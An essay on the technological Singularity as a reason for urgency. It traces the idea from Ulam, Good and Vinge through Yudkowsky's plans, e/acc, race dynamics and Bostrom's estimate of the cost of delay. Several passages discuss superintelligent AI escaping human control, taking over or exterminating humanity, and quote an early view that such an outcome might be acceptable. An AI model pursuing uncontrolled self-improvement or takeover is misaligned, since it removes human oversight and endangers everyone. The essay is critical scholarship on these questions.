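# The technological Singularity as an argument for urgency and priority

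## What the Singularity is and how it becomes a reason for haste

The technological Singularity is a supposed future point at which intelligence greater than human drives technological change so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. In the most common version, the intelligence belongs to machines. A program that is good at designing programs produces a better designer than itself, which then does the same. People who expect a Singularity disagree about when it would come, how long it would take and whether humans would be better off afterwards. Since the 1960s, some of them have also argued that the prospect should decide what people work on now. Someone can accept that machines will one day surpass people and still see no reason to change any plans, because the argument for doing so requires several steps beyond the forecast.

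### Where the word and the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his fellow mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam, who had known von Neumann for some 25 years, recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its known form. (In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite.) Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of them chose the term. Just before recalling it, he reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science because people's interests would move elsewhere. The passage does not mention thinking machines.

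Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* goes back to 1951, when Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". It also includes the British statistician I. J. Good, who was writing about the subject by 1959. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a little more money. Its makers would teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought science would develop explosively at that stage.

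The most quoted version of the argument is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as one that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), spells out a step that Good left implicit. If humans designed the first such machine, and it designs better than humans do, then it can design a machine better than itself. That machine can do the same, and so on. Writers now use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which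 an AI system improves the means by which it or its successor is improved.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage tend to omit this condition. Chalmers's stops just before it, and so does the one in organism.earth's online collection, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The omission matters a good deal to what follows, because it removes the passage's warning and leaves only its promise.

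Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The entry also reprints part of his column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, where he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Long Now Foundation explains the physics behind this image with a quotation from Stephen Hawking. At the centre of a black hole, the known laws break down, which makes prediction impossible. Vinge was complaining partly as a writer, because a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead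 now had to include a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later he expanded the column into a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become superhuman through intimate links with computers, or biology might improve the human brain. Any of these would be enough, but he insisted that the Singularity required superhuman minds, whereas he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without such minds there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He expected a break because of a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans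 run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster; minds that ran such trials faster still would surpass people as people surpass animals. Vinge admitted that for the aftermath he had "only analogies to point to". The comparison with evolution gives some reason to expect a large difference but doesn't show how quickly it would arrive.

Vinge's conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge 2005), explain that a singularity in his sense is a place where some regularity is lost and the rules change, and that nothing need become infinite there. Chalmers describes an argument that does lead to an infinity, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put forward in 1985. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and that the designers are themselves programs running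 on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to four, so after four years there would have been infinitely many doublings. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers says, but machines might still speed up to whatever limit physics sets, and he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near that limit.

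The word reached a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145*, 2011). This definition leaves out superhuman minds and treats the Singularity as a period rather than an event. Kurzweil based his forecast on the claim that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate, so that the twenty-first century would bring something like twenty thousand years of progress rather than a hundred. In the book's first chapter, which The Kurzweil Library reproduces, he also used the image of a black hole, though he had in mind its pull on matter approaching it, whereas Vinge had meant the part that nobody can see into. Kurzweil thought that the approaching Singularity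 was already changing "every institution and aspect of human life".

Much of the early debate about these texts took place among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and their present level of intelligence. The appeal to them is clear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different version of the NASA paper. In the best outcome Vinge can imagine, humans become their own successors and live for as long as they can make the universe last. The Extropians, a transhumanist circle active from the late 1980s into the 2000s, ran a mailing list that hosted early debate about the Singularity. Kurzweil's argument reached them four years before his book. Molloy (2001), in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, pasted Kurzweil's entire précis into a message, explaining that such pages tend to vanish from the Net. Universities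 took much less notice. In 2010 Chalmers regretted that the discussion had still taken place largely in internet forums, popular books and the workshops of one small independent institute.

### Three meanings, three kinds of advice

The Extropians' FAQ once defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, asked what was supposed to follow from that. He wanted theses with premises and consequences, and he found three, each with a modest form and a strong one. He described them in a 2007 essay for the blog of his institute, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013.

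He called the first accelerating change, and named Kurzweil among its advocates. On this view, technology feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people expect about as much change as they have lived through. In its strong form, the view is that progress follows smooth curves, so one can forecast fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Such forecasts help inventors with timing. Kurzweil told Edge in an interview that most inventors fail because the conditions their product needs are not all in place when it appears, and that he began studying trends in order to "catch the wave at the right time". An inventor who trusts the forecasts will design for the parts that will be on sale in three years, but they are no reason to drop other work or to try to change where technology is heading.

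The second thesis, advocated by Vinge, is the event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole. It holds that minds better than human will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong form adds that nobody can predict what such minds would do without being as clever as they are. Predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, for example, requires playing at its level. On this view, people should stop making detailed plans for the period after such minds appear and put any effort into what comes before. Vinge gives the example of a novelist who cannot set a story a century ahead, and a ministry drafting pension rules for the same century would have the same difficulty.

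Yudkowsky's third thesis, which he held himself, is Good's intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the thesis, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off on average more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, below the threshold of one, a first improvement yields about ten in all and the process dies out, while at 1.1 the expected number keeps growing until something outside the process stops it. Someone who believes this has a reason to care about the first machine in the series, because later ones come from its designs rather than people's. A laboratory that took Good's condition about docility seriously would work out how to control a system before letting it design its successor.

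Yudkowsky argued that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones are contradictory. For example, extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both the event horizon, on which no such description is possible, and the intelligence explosion, on which progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. This classification is useful, but the texts do not fit it neatly. In 1993 Vinge wrote of superhuman minds creating still smarter ones on ever shorter timescales, and said that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway"; in 2005 he called what lies beyond the Singularity less predictable than what came before, which is a much weaker claim than calling it unpredictable. Chalmers treats Good's mechanism as the core sense of the word and the rest as looser or stricter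 uses of it.

### From a forecast to a priority

By 1994 the idea that a coming Singularity should decide what people work on was familiar enough to be mocked. A piece in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, made fun of people who talked excitedly about the Singularity and thought it pointless to work in "doomed" fields such as microelectronics, or in genetic engineering, which was already "obsolete". The writers discussed so far seldom set out the urgency argument in order, but it has five premises.

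1. Greater-than-human intelligence, and the runaway change that would follow from it, can happen.
2. It is near enough to fall within the lifetimes of people now at work.
3. Its stakes exceed those of any other cause.
4. What people do beforehand changes the outcome.
5. The work that changes the outcome cannot wait.

The conclusion is that people who are able to do this work should put it ahead of other causes, and should begin now.

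Chalmers gave the first premise its most careful defence. He argued that AI will reach the human level within centuries, that AI beyond any human will follow within decades, and that AI far beyond any human will follow within decades of that, in each case unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to prevent it. His practical advice was correspondingly mild. He thought that even a small chance of a Singularity makes it worth thinking about what form it might take and whether anyone can influence it for the better. Someone could accept all of this and still spend only a few hours a month on the subject.

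The third premise is a comparison, and writers often defend only half of it. Chalmers lists an end to poverty and a cure for every known disease among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers. Those stakes are enormous, but whether they exceed those of preventing nuclear war, for example, depends on how likely the outcomes are as well as how much is at stake. Vinge himself accepted in 2005 that some other catastrophe might come first.

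The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the event horizon. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can know which preparations would improve it. Vinge saw this difficulty. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things set off, and held that people are free to set its "initial conditions", but he granted that the right nudge might not be clear. The urgency argument therefore needs a future that is strange enough to matter more than anything else but predictable enough that present work has a foreseeable effect on it.

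The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about 33 per cent. Defenders can reply that a third is enough when so much is at stake, and that even a far smaller chance would be. This reply has force, but it makes the argument depend less on the forecast and more on a rule about how to act on small chances of very large outcomes.

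The fifth premise turns importance into urgency. A problem is important because of what is at stake, but work on it is urgent only if it has to start soon to be of use. For a family with a small child, university fees fifteen years from now may be the largest expense ahead. The fees matter more than the gas bill due on Friday, yet the gas bill is urgent and the choice of a university is not, because the family can choose later, when they know more about the child. If wages are low, however, they have to start saving for the fees now, even though the fees are still fifteen years away.

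How soon people must prepare for the Singularity depends partly on how long the change takes once it has started, which writers on the subject call the takeoff. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, lasting years, from a hard one that might be over in less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which some people remain cleverer than the machines for fifty years after the machines reach average human intelligence. Those people could test the programs repeatedly and build institutions around them, with far greater resources than anyone has today. There would then be little point in planning for superintelligence now, however much depended on it. In a hard takeoff, any work that is going to help must be finished before the takeoff starts. People who agree on when the first human-level machine will arrive, and on how much is at stake, can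 therefore still disagree about whether to do anything this year.

### One argument, four demands

Together, the five premises still leave open what someone who accepts them should do. The third covers the size of the stakes but not whether the likely outcome is good or bad, and the fourth does not specify exactly what people can change. Writers have filled these two gaps in four main ways.

| Demand | What its holders expect otherwise | What they think people can change | The work that cannot wait |
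|---|---|---|---|
| Hasten it | Great benefits come late, or too late | The date | Building the machines |
| Make it safe | A powerful machine does harm that nobody intended | The design and goals of the first machines | Research on control, before construction |
| Prepare for it | It comes much as it would have anyway, and finds people unready | The state in which people and institutions meet it | New tools, skills and institutions |
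| Slow it down | It comes before anyone knows how to handle it | The date, in the other direction | Limits on development |

The disagreements are partly about values and partly about facts. Vinge thought that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first, and a person who agrees with him has no reason to make the demand in the last row of the table. Chalmers counted deliberate prevention among the things that could stop a Singularity, which leaves that option possible. No one can consistently demand that the same machine be both hastened and slowed at the same time, but the other demands combine more easily. For example, someone who wants safety research finished first may want a delay to allow time for it. Good's 1965 paper already combines two of the four demands, since he wanted the ultraintelligent machine built early but also made its value depend on its docility.

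## The case for bringing it about sooner

People who want the Singularity sooner usually give one or both of two reasons. Some argue that a superhuman mind could rescue people who are dying now, so people it might have saved die each day it is delayed. Others fear that a different technology will destroy civilisation unless such a mind arrives in time to prevent it. These reasons call for different degrees of haste. Preventing a catastrophe sets a deadline, and arriving a year ahead of it gains little, whereas under the first argument an earlier arrival would always save more people.

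### Good's claim about survival

Good claimed that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but he did not name the danger when he made the claim. His next sentence is about the engineering and the need to understand the human brain better. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat thinks Good saw humanity beset by problems too complex for people to solve unaided, such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Good had also seen machines help to save a country, because he had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, where early computers helped to break German ciphers during the Second World War.

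The dates fit this reading. Good based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and in January 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. But Barrat concedes that Good's work at Bletchley Park did not lead directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Good said in a 1996 interview that he wrote the paper after studying artificial neural networks. The wartime explanation is therefore a plausible reconstruction by Barrat.

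Good (1962) explains more clearly what the machines would be for in an earlier chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" once machines took over the hardest problems of science. He also thought that machines could give useful political and economic advice if they were "properly 'motivated'". People would need this advice partly because the machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and put people out of work by designing cheap robots.

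He wanted there to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he suggested, the two machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves, which he called a possible route to world government. The passage is half joking ("Oracles of the world unite!"), but it does describe how a machine might help people survive the Cold War. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and thought it would be well worth the price. In the 1965 paper, quoted on organism.earth, he was more cautious and called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

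Good also answered B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer who had remarked that it was easier to make human brains in the usual way than to build a machine as intelligent as a man. Good said the remark overlooked the intelligence explosion. A machine with only ordinary abilities would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that for twice the money it could be ultraintelligent. The case for building such a machine early depends heavily on that guess. If ultraintelligence cost a thousand times as much as ordinary ability, the first machines would have only ordinary abilities and would remain a poor investment for a long time.

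He knew that the benefits depended on the machines' goals. In 1959, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He did not explain how to do this. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to solve the problems that an ethical machine seemed to require, so in 1982 he considered the option of building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the solutions. But the machine would have to be trustworthy before it gave the answers that were supposed to make it trustworthy.

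Good changed his mind near the end of his life. In 1962 he had imagined the machines of two rival powers settling the rivalry for them. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note for an award from a computing society, and Barrat later read the note among Good's papers. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

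The roboticist Hans Moravec also made a version of the survival argument. In a 1988 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he grants that intelligent machines threaten our existence and asks why anyone should "rush headlong" into building them. He answers that we will sooner or later face a deadly virus, an asteroid or an expanding sun, and that a larger and more capable culture has a better chance of coping. This is a good reason to build such machines eventually but a much weaker reason to hurry, since most of these disasters are so rare or so distant that a delay of fifty years would hardly change the odds. The virus is the exception, but the case for hurrying would then depend on how the machines compare with vaccines and disease surveillance.

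### The daily death toll

Yudkowsky wrote *Staring into the Singularity* as a teenager in 1996 and later revised it several times. He claimed that a problem is hard only relative to a given level of intelligence. A slightly better mind, he wrote, would find some impossible problems obvious, and a much better one would find all of them obvious. He declared that he had had enough of dictatorships, disease, old age and hunger, and of a planet where 150,000 people died every day. People no longer had to look away from these things, he argued, because they could now end them.

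Yudkowsky (2000) used the same figure in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a later text that also set out what his fellow believers had in common. He wrote that he could accept the reality of child abuse, torture and old age because he was working to end all of it permanently. He added a more personal reason, which was that all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to stay alive until the Singularity. He argued that delay would not change the basic choices facing humanity and would condemn many living people to "certain death by old age".

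The daily death toll is persuasive because it presents delay as causing deaths, whereas most people think of a postponed invention as a missed benefit, like a railway line that opens two years late. If the invention would end death, whoever postpones it is responsible for everyone who dies in the meantime. The toll covers deaths from every cause, so it is the right number only if the new mind could and would prevent all of them almost at once. If the mind took twenty years to learn how to stop ageing, and treating everyone took another twenty, bringing its arrival forward by a day would save far fewer people than the toll suggests.

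The claim about hard problems also explains why other work came to seem pointless. If enough intelligence can solve every problem, then someone who wants to cure cancer or end poverty should help to build the mind that will do it. According to Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, Singularitarians worked only on technologies that led to the Singularity, and let other advances either become "moot" or wait until they could develop rapidly afterwards. Worley hoped that the FAQ would reach someone who would help write the necessary program "rather than die a starving artist in some gutter".

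How much other work this rules out depends on the date. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop and would then save 10,000 lives a year. If the Singularity comes in ten years and cures everything, the drug is wasted effort. If it comes in thirty, the drug saves 180,000 people over eighteen years of use. Worley reported that Singularitarians' predictions ran from the present to around 2030, a range wide enough to make the drug either worthless or very valuable. A Singularitarian unsure of the date could still have preferred to work on AI, but had no grounds for calling the drug moot.

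Yudkowsky thought that people's differing beliefs about the Singularity should have surprisingly little effect on how they divide their efforts. In his view, someone who expects only very rapid economic growth and an end to hunger should divide her efforts in much the same way as someone who expects the whole planet to become a computer. That would follow if both expected the same work to bring about the outcome they favour. But someone who thinks ordinary economic progress will end hunger has no special reason to write a self-improving program, and might do more good by improving harvests.

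### What the Singularity required of its friends

Until then, "Singularitarian" had meant a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky redefined it as a person who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". He graded this effort at 25 per cent for helping when a chance came along, 50 per cent for looking for chances, and 80 per cent for planning and creating them. He admitted that, for the time being, activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

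His other principles included that Singularitarians had to want the Singularity for all of humanity, and to count another person's success in building the first AI as their own. Someone who hoped to become the first superhuman mind and leave other people behind did not qualify as a Singularitarian. The goal was also personal, so each of them needed no permission or company to pursue it and would carry on even if all the others died.

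Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression, which forbade attempts to stop other people's technologies, did the most to turn the forecast into a demand for speed. He believed that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, would inevitably lead to "a planetwide and very short war", but he opposed banning it for several reasons. A ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. Some transhumanists feared AI and put their hopes in nanotechnology, so the two camps would start sabotaging each other. A law against one new technology would prepare the way for laws against the rest, including AI. He also did not trust himself to know which research was safe to stop, since nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for building the computers that AI needed.

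He had ruled out slowing the dangerous technology, so he could only speed up the helpful one. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence," he wrote, and people could choose only which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because an intelligence, unlike a weapon, can have a conscience. The argument is valid if people have no other choice. But he also said he fully supported stopping the proliferation of dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons, and objected only to suppressing their development. Governments that can limit a weapon's spread after its invention can sometimes gain time, which gives people options beyond choosing which technology comes first.

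### A plan with a deadline

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the public release of *The Plan to Singularity*, which he later called the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity. He said its dates were not forecasts. He argued that the project should aim to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because that was probably the deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies. He defined success as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as any event that killed all intelligent life in the solar system.

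The central object of the plan was a "seed AI", a program that would start out duller than a human being and pass the human level by recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought that no single project with realistic funding could write so complex a program. He therefore proposed to spread the work in stages:

1. A small team would write the core of an AI system and publish its source code, so that volunteers could improve it, as they had done with the Linux operating system.
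2. Companies would use the system to make their own programming cheaper, at first as an intelligent tool for finding errors in code. Information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, by his figures, and he expected a significant cut in development costs to attract an industry.
3. The industry would pay for further improvements, and for the computing power to make them.
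4. A final project would build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

The second stage is the cleverest part of the plan because it works even if no one else believes in the Singularity. For example, a manager who had never heard of the Singularity could help bring it closer by buying a better debugger.

The plan also called for a non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute, to take donations and pay for the first prototype and the final project. Yudkowsky expected it to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. He did not count on small donations, since even institutions that ask for them typically get 80 per cent of their funds from a few large donors. He hoped the cause would become popular among Silicon Valley millionaires. He thought a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity if they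 had unlimited time, but that more money was needed because time was short.

He gave a good deal of thought to opposition. On the "easiest, safest path", the project would have rich supporters in Silicon Valley, politicians would not interfere, and people who feared technology would be worrying about something else. By "safest" he meant that nobody would stop the work. He doubted that this path was possible, since the public would find out eventually. If the United States passed awkward laws, the volunteers might have to move the project to Australia or even China. The plan's table of contents has nearly seventy headings, including one on blocking patents and another on the Board of Directors, but none on the machine's goals or how to control it. Judging by the listed sizes, the longest section covers what to do if nanotechnology comes first.

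The Institute's founding in July 2000 made much of the plan obsolete. Yudkowsky now thought that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed. A private research team would design it in three stages, without publishing the source code and perhaps without needing an industry. He kept the older strategy as a fallback. The new approach was faster in theory, but it excluded the many outside programmers who would have seen the system before it was finished.

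### The premise that a smarter mind would help

Put together, the early case for speed runs roughly as follows.

1. Unless a catastrophe comes first, someone will eventually create a mind greater than human.
2. Such a mind could end ageing, disease and poverty, and could protect people from superweapons.
3. Until it exists, some 150,000 people die every day and the danger of a catastrophe continues.
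4. People now alive can bring the date forward by their own work.
5. The mind would use its abilities for the good of people.

The conclusion is that those who can do this work should do it before anything else, and that nobody should delay it. The first four steps are about what is possible, and writers who wanted speed spent most of their effort on them. The fifth step is about what the mind would choose to do, and the conclusion depends on it. If the mind were indifferent to people, creating it a day sooner would shorten the life of everyone then alive by a day.

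Yudkowsky had an argument for the fifth step. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be "super-ethical". He reasoned that people in the past, himself included, had been wrong about deep questions and had lacked the arguments that would have corrected them. He concluded that a much greater intelligence would find those arguments, and so would judge right and wrong better than any human could. When he revised his principles in 2001, he still thought such a mind would probably be highly ethical, but he no longer knew whether that meant kindness and love.

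A brilliant chemist can tell a medicine from a poison more reliably than her neighbours can, but they can't infer from her skill which one she would give them. Similarly, greater intelligence may well correct a mind's mistakes about facts, and perhaps some of its mistakes about ethics, but we need a separate argument to show that the mind will act on what it knows and that what it finds to be right includes keeping people alive.

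Yudkowsky wrote that if superintelligences did break people up for their atoms, perhaps they would be right to do so, and people who understood the matter fully would agree. Even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, he argued, creating one "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. This position is consistent for someone who values intelligence above human survival, but it cannot rest on the argument that superintelligence would save lives, because that argument gives no reason to want a machine that would kill everyone.

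Worley thought that such a mind, if anyone produced it at the time he was writing, would very probably be hostile, stupid or evil. He expected the chance of disaster to fall, however, because the research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer. If so, going quickly does not conflict with going carefully. His only support for this was the expectation that people would learn by writing such programs, but they can learn that way only if they survive their mistakes. A team could also learn to make a system cleverer much faster than it learned to make it kind.

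*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the Singularity Institute published within a year of its founding, first addressed whether creating a human-equivalent or greater mind "will benefit the world", a step missing from the case for speed. It also set out design features intended to make such a mind benevolent. Yudkowsky's demand for speed weakened more slowly than his confidence. In a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he allowed that in 2001 he might have flinched from slowing a movement that had seemed "so right and so necessary".

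### Speed without the Singularity

New advocates took up the case for speed after Yudkowsky had given it up. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began among pseudonymous writers on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos, whom *Forbes* identified in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Early e/acc writers described a "technocapital singularity", a runaway process driven by markets and machines together. They also said they had no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. This view is close to that of the earlier Yudkowsky, who could accept a successor that exterminated humanity, and their case has the same problem with the death toll.

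In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. He expected AI to find cures and to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He described deaths as a form of murder if they could have been prevented by AI that was kept from existing. He appealed to Kurzweil's idea of accelerating returns, but his argument about deaths does not need a Singularity, because the AI he described could save people without being superhuman.

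That makes the claim easier to believe and to check. Software that notices a tumour earlier than a radiologist does will save some patients, and some will die if a regulator delays it for no good reason. This example supports approving such software quickly, but it does not show that a laboratory should hurry to train the most powerful general system it can. A person can consistently want quick approval and oppose that hurry. Without a runaway, AI also becomes one way of saving lives among many, rather than a cause that makes the others moot. Anyone deciding where to put her money or her working life would have to compare its cost per life saved with that of vaccines and clean water.

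## The case for making it safe before it arrives

People who ask for safety first accept most of the case for speed but reject its assumption that a superhuman mind would want to help. They argue that its builders must learn how to give it the right goals before anyone switches it on, because afterwards it may be too capable for people to correct. Yudkowsky moved from favoring speed to favoring safety first in about three years, and later described in detail how his view changed.

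### How Yudkowsky came to stop

In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. He also thought he had proved that building one was right if anything was right at all, so nobody had a good reason to object. In his 2008 post *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls the thought that made him doubt this view. Some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. They would then have a motive to support a rival project that respected their wish, and he could not bear the idea of groups fighting over the Singularity. He was also thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather stay alive whether or not life had meaning.

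Yudkowsky therefore began to design a fallback morality, in case a superintelligence found no reasons of its own to do anything. He thought this was a small fix, but it required him to specify a morality in terms a programmer could use. He had never had to do that while he could leave the question to the machine.

He called the new subject Friendly AI. By his own account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, it changed his plans very little at first. He gave up the idea of an open-source project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he still meant to start writing code as soon as the Institute had the money. He could admit a 10 per cent chance, and later a 20 per cent chance, that he had been wrong without having to ask whether his whole strategy still made sense. He had formed that strategy when he thought AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous.

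The larger change came in 2002, partly through a science-fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write, in which an imaginary physical effect forced a particular outcome without any mind choosing it. As he explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he compared this device with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If its programmer reverses the scores, the same search will look for ways to lose, with the same skill. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would likewise steer the world towards whatever its utility function (the rule that scores possible outcomes) ranked highest.

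He then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and decided that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. Tools are useful for almost any goal, so a machine that had not yet found a goal would presumably keep making them.

After that he stopped, a decision that *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates to late 2002. The hardest part, he writes, was telling people that he was not ready to write code. Other researchers respected code, or at least a company that would produce some once it had funding, but they did not know how to regard someone who was still working out what he needed to know. He had previously assumed that the best available project deserved to go ahead. He now thought that the difficulty of the problem did not depend on the quality of the competition,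 and that a team could be better than all its rivals and still kill everyone. His new rule was not to proceed until he positively knew that it was safe.

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections about six years later, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. A reader who commented on one of the posts remembered the change happening about a year earlier. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the final break to 2003. He also meant the posts as lessons in admitting a mistake, so they may make the change look sharper than it was.

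The argument about optimization does not depend on the dates. It shows that great intelligence can serve a terrible goal, which refutes Yudkowsky's earlier belief that any superintelligence would do right, but it doesn't show how likely a terrible goal is. Yudkowsky thought that acceptable goals were a very small fraction of all possible goals, and complained that other researchers responded by asking how he could be sure they would not win the lottery. The lottery is a poor comparison for either side because designers, unlike ticket buyers, can aim for a particular result. How often they would succeed depends on how well they can specify a goal and check the result, and nobody in 2002 had a machine to test this on.

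Some critics think Yudkowsky's reversal changed his conclusion more than his habits of reasoning. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* presents evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. If so, his change of mind is little evidence that he was right the second time, and the case for safety has to rest on other arguments.

### What if someone else gets there first?

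Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that nobody else had to follow Yudkowsky's rule. He expected that making a powerful AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that solved friendliness before building would probably lose the race. He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things.

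Yudkowsky answered that engineers could not add friendliness to a finished machine, because it ruled out large classes of design from the start. In his view, safety research and AI research were therefore the same research done in a particular style. He added that people had to put their rivals and "the ticking clock" out of their minds before they could see what the problem required. Legg was not persuaded, because he thought a small group working on a harder version of the problem, with fewer methods open to it, was unlikely to finish first, and that otherwise its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

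Both men had a point, because they were answering different questions. A team whose machine would kill everyone gains nothing by finishing before a rival whose machine would do the same. Legg worried that a careful team might still be working on its machine when the rival finished.

The disagreement depends on how much safety a team gives up and how much more likely it becomes to finish first, as some invented figures show. Suppose a careful team has a one in five chance of finishing first, and its machine would be safe nine times out of ten, while a rival's would be safe one time in twenty. The overall chance of a safe result is then 22 per cent. If the team dropped all its precautions and became as reckless as its rivals, the chance would fall to 5 per cent however fast it worked. But if it dropped only some of them, so that it finished first half the time with a machine that was safe six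 times out of ten, the chance would rise to 32.5 per cent. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman thought that cutting precautions to beat someone worse could be right, but that the argument goes wrong when people apply it with a bias in their own favour.

A safety researcher could also hope that whoever finished first would use her results. That hope is easier to defend than the plan to win the race, but it depends on rivals being willing to read the work and accept the drawbacks of using it. Or she could ask everyone to wait. The Institute, now called MIRI, advocates a halt today, but in 2008 Yudkowsky still doubted that governments could do anything sensible about AI, and he had come to doubt science and private industry as well.

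### The price of a delay

Even someone who accepted that a careful approach was safer could object that, with 150,000 people dying every day, too many would die during a ten-year research programme. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known answer by presenting the loss from delay as far larger than Yudkowsky had.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling other stars. He took the local supercluster of galaxies to contain about 10¹³ stars and supposed that each could support 10¹⁰ people, roughly the population of the Earth. If those 10²³ people each live for a century, then a century of delay loses 10²³ potential lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is some 10¹⁴ lives per second, after rounding up. This was his cautious estimate. If computers could run human minds as programs, he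 put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second.

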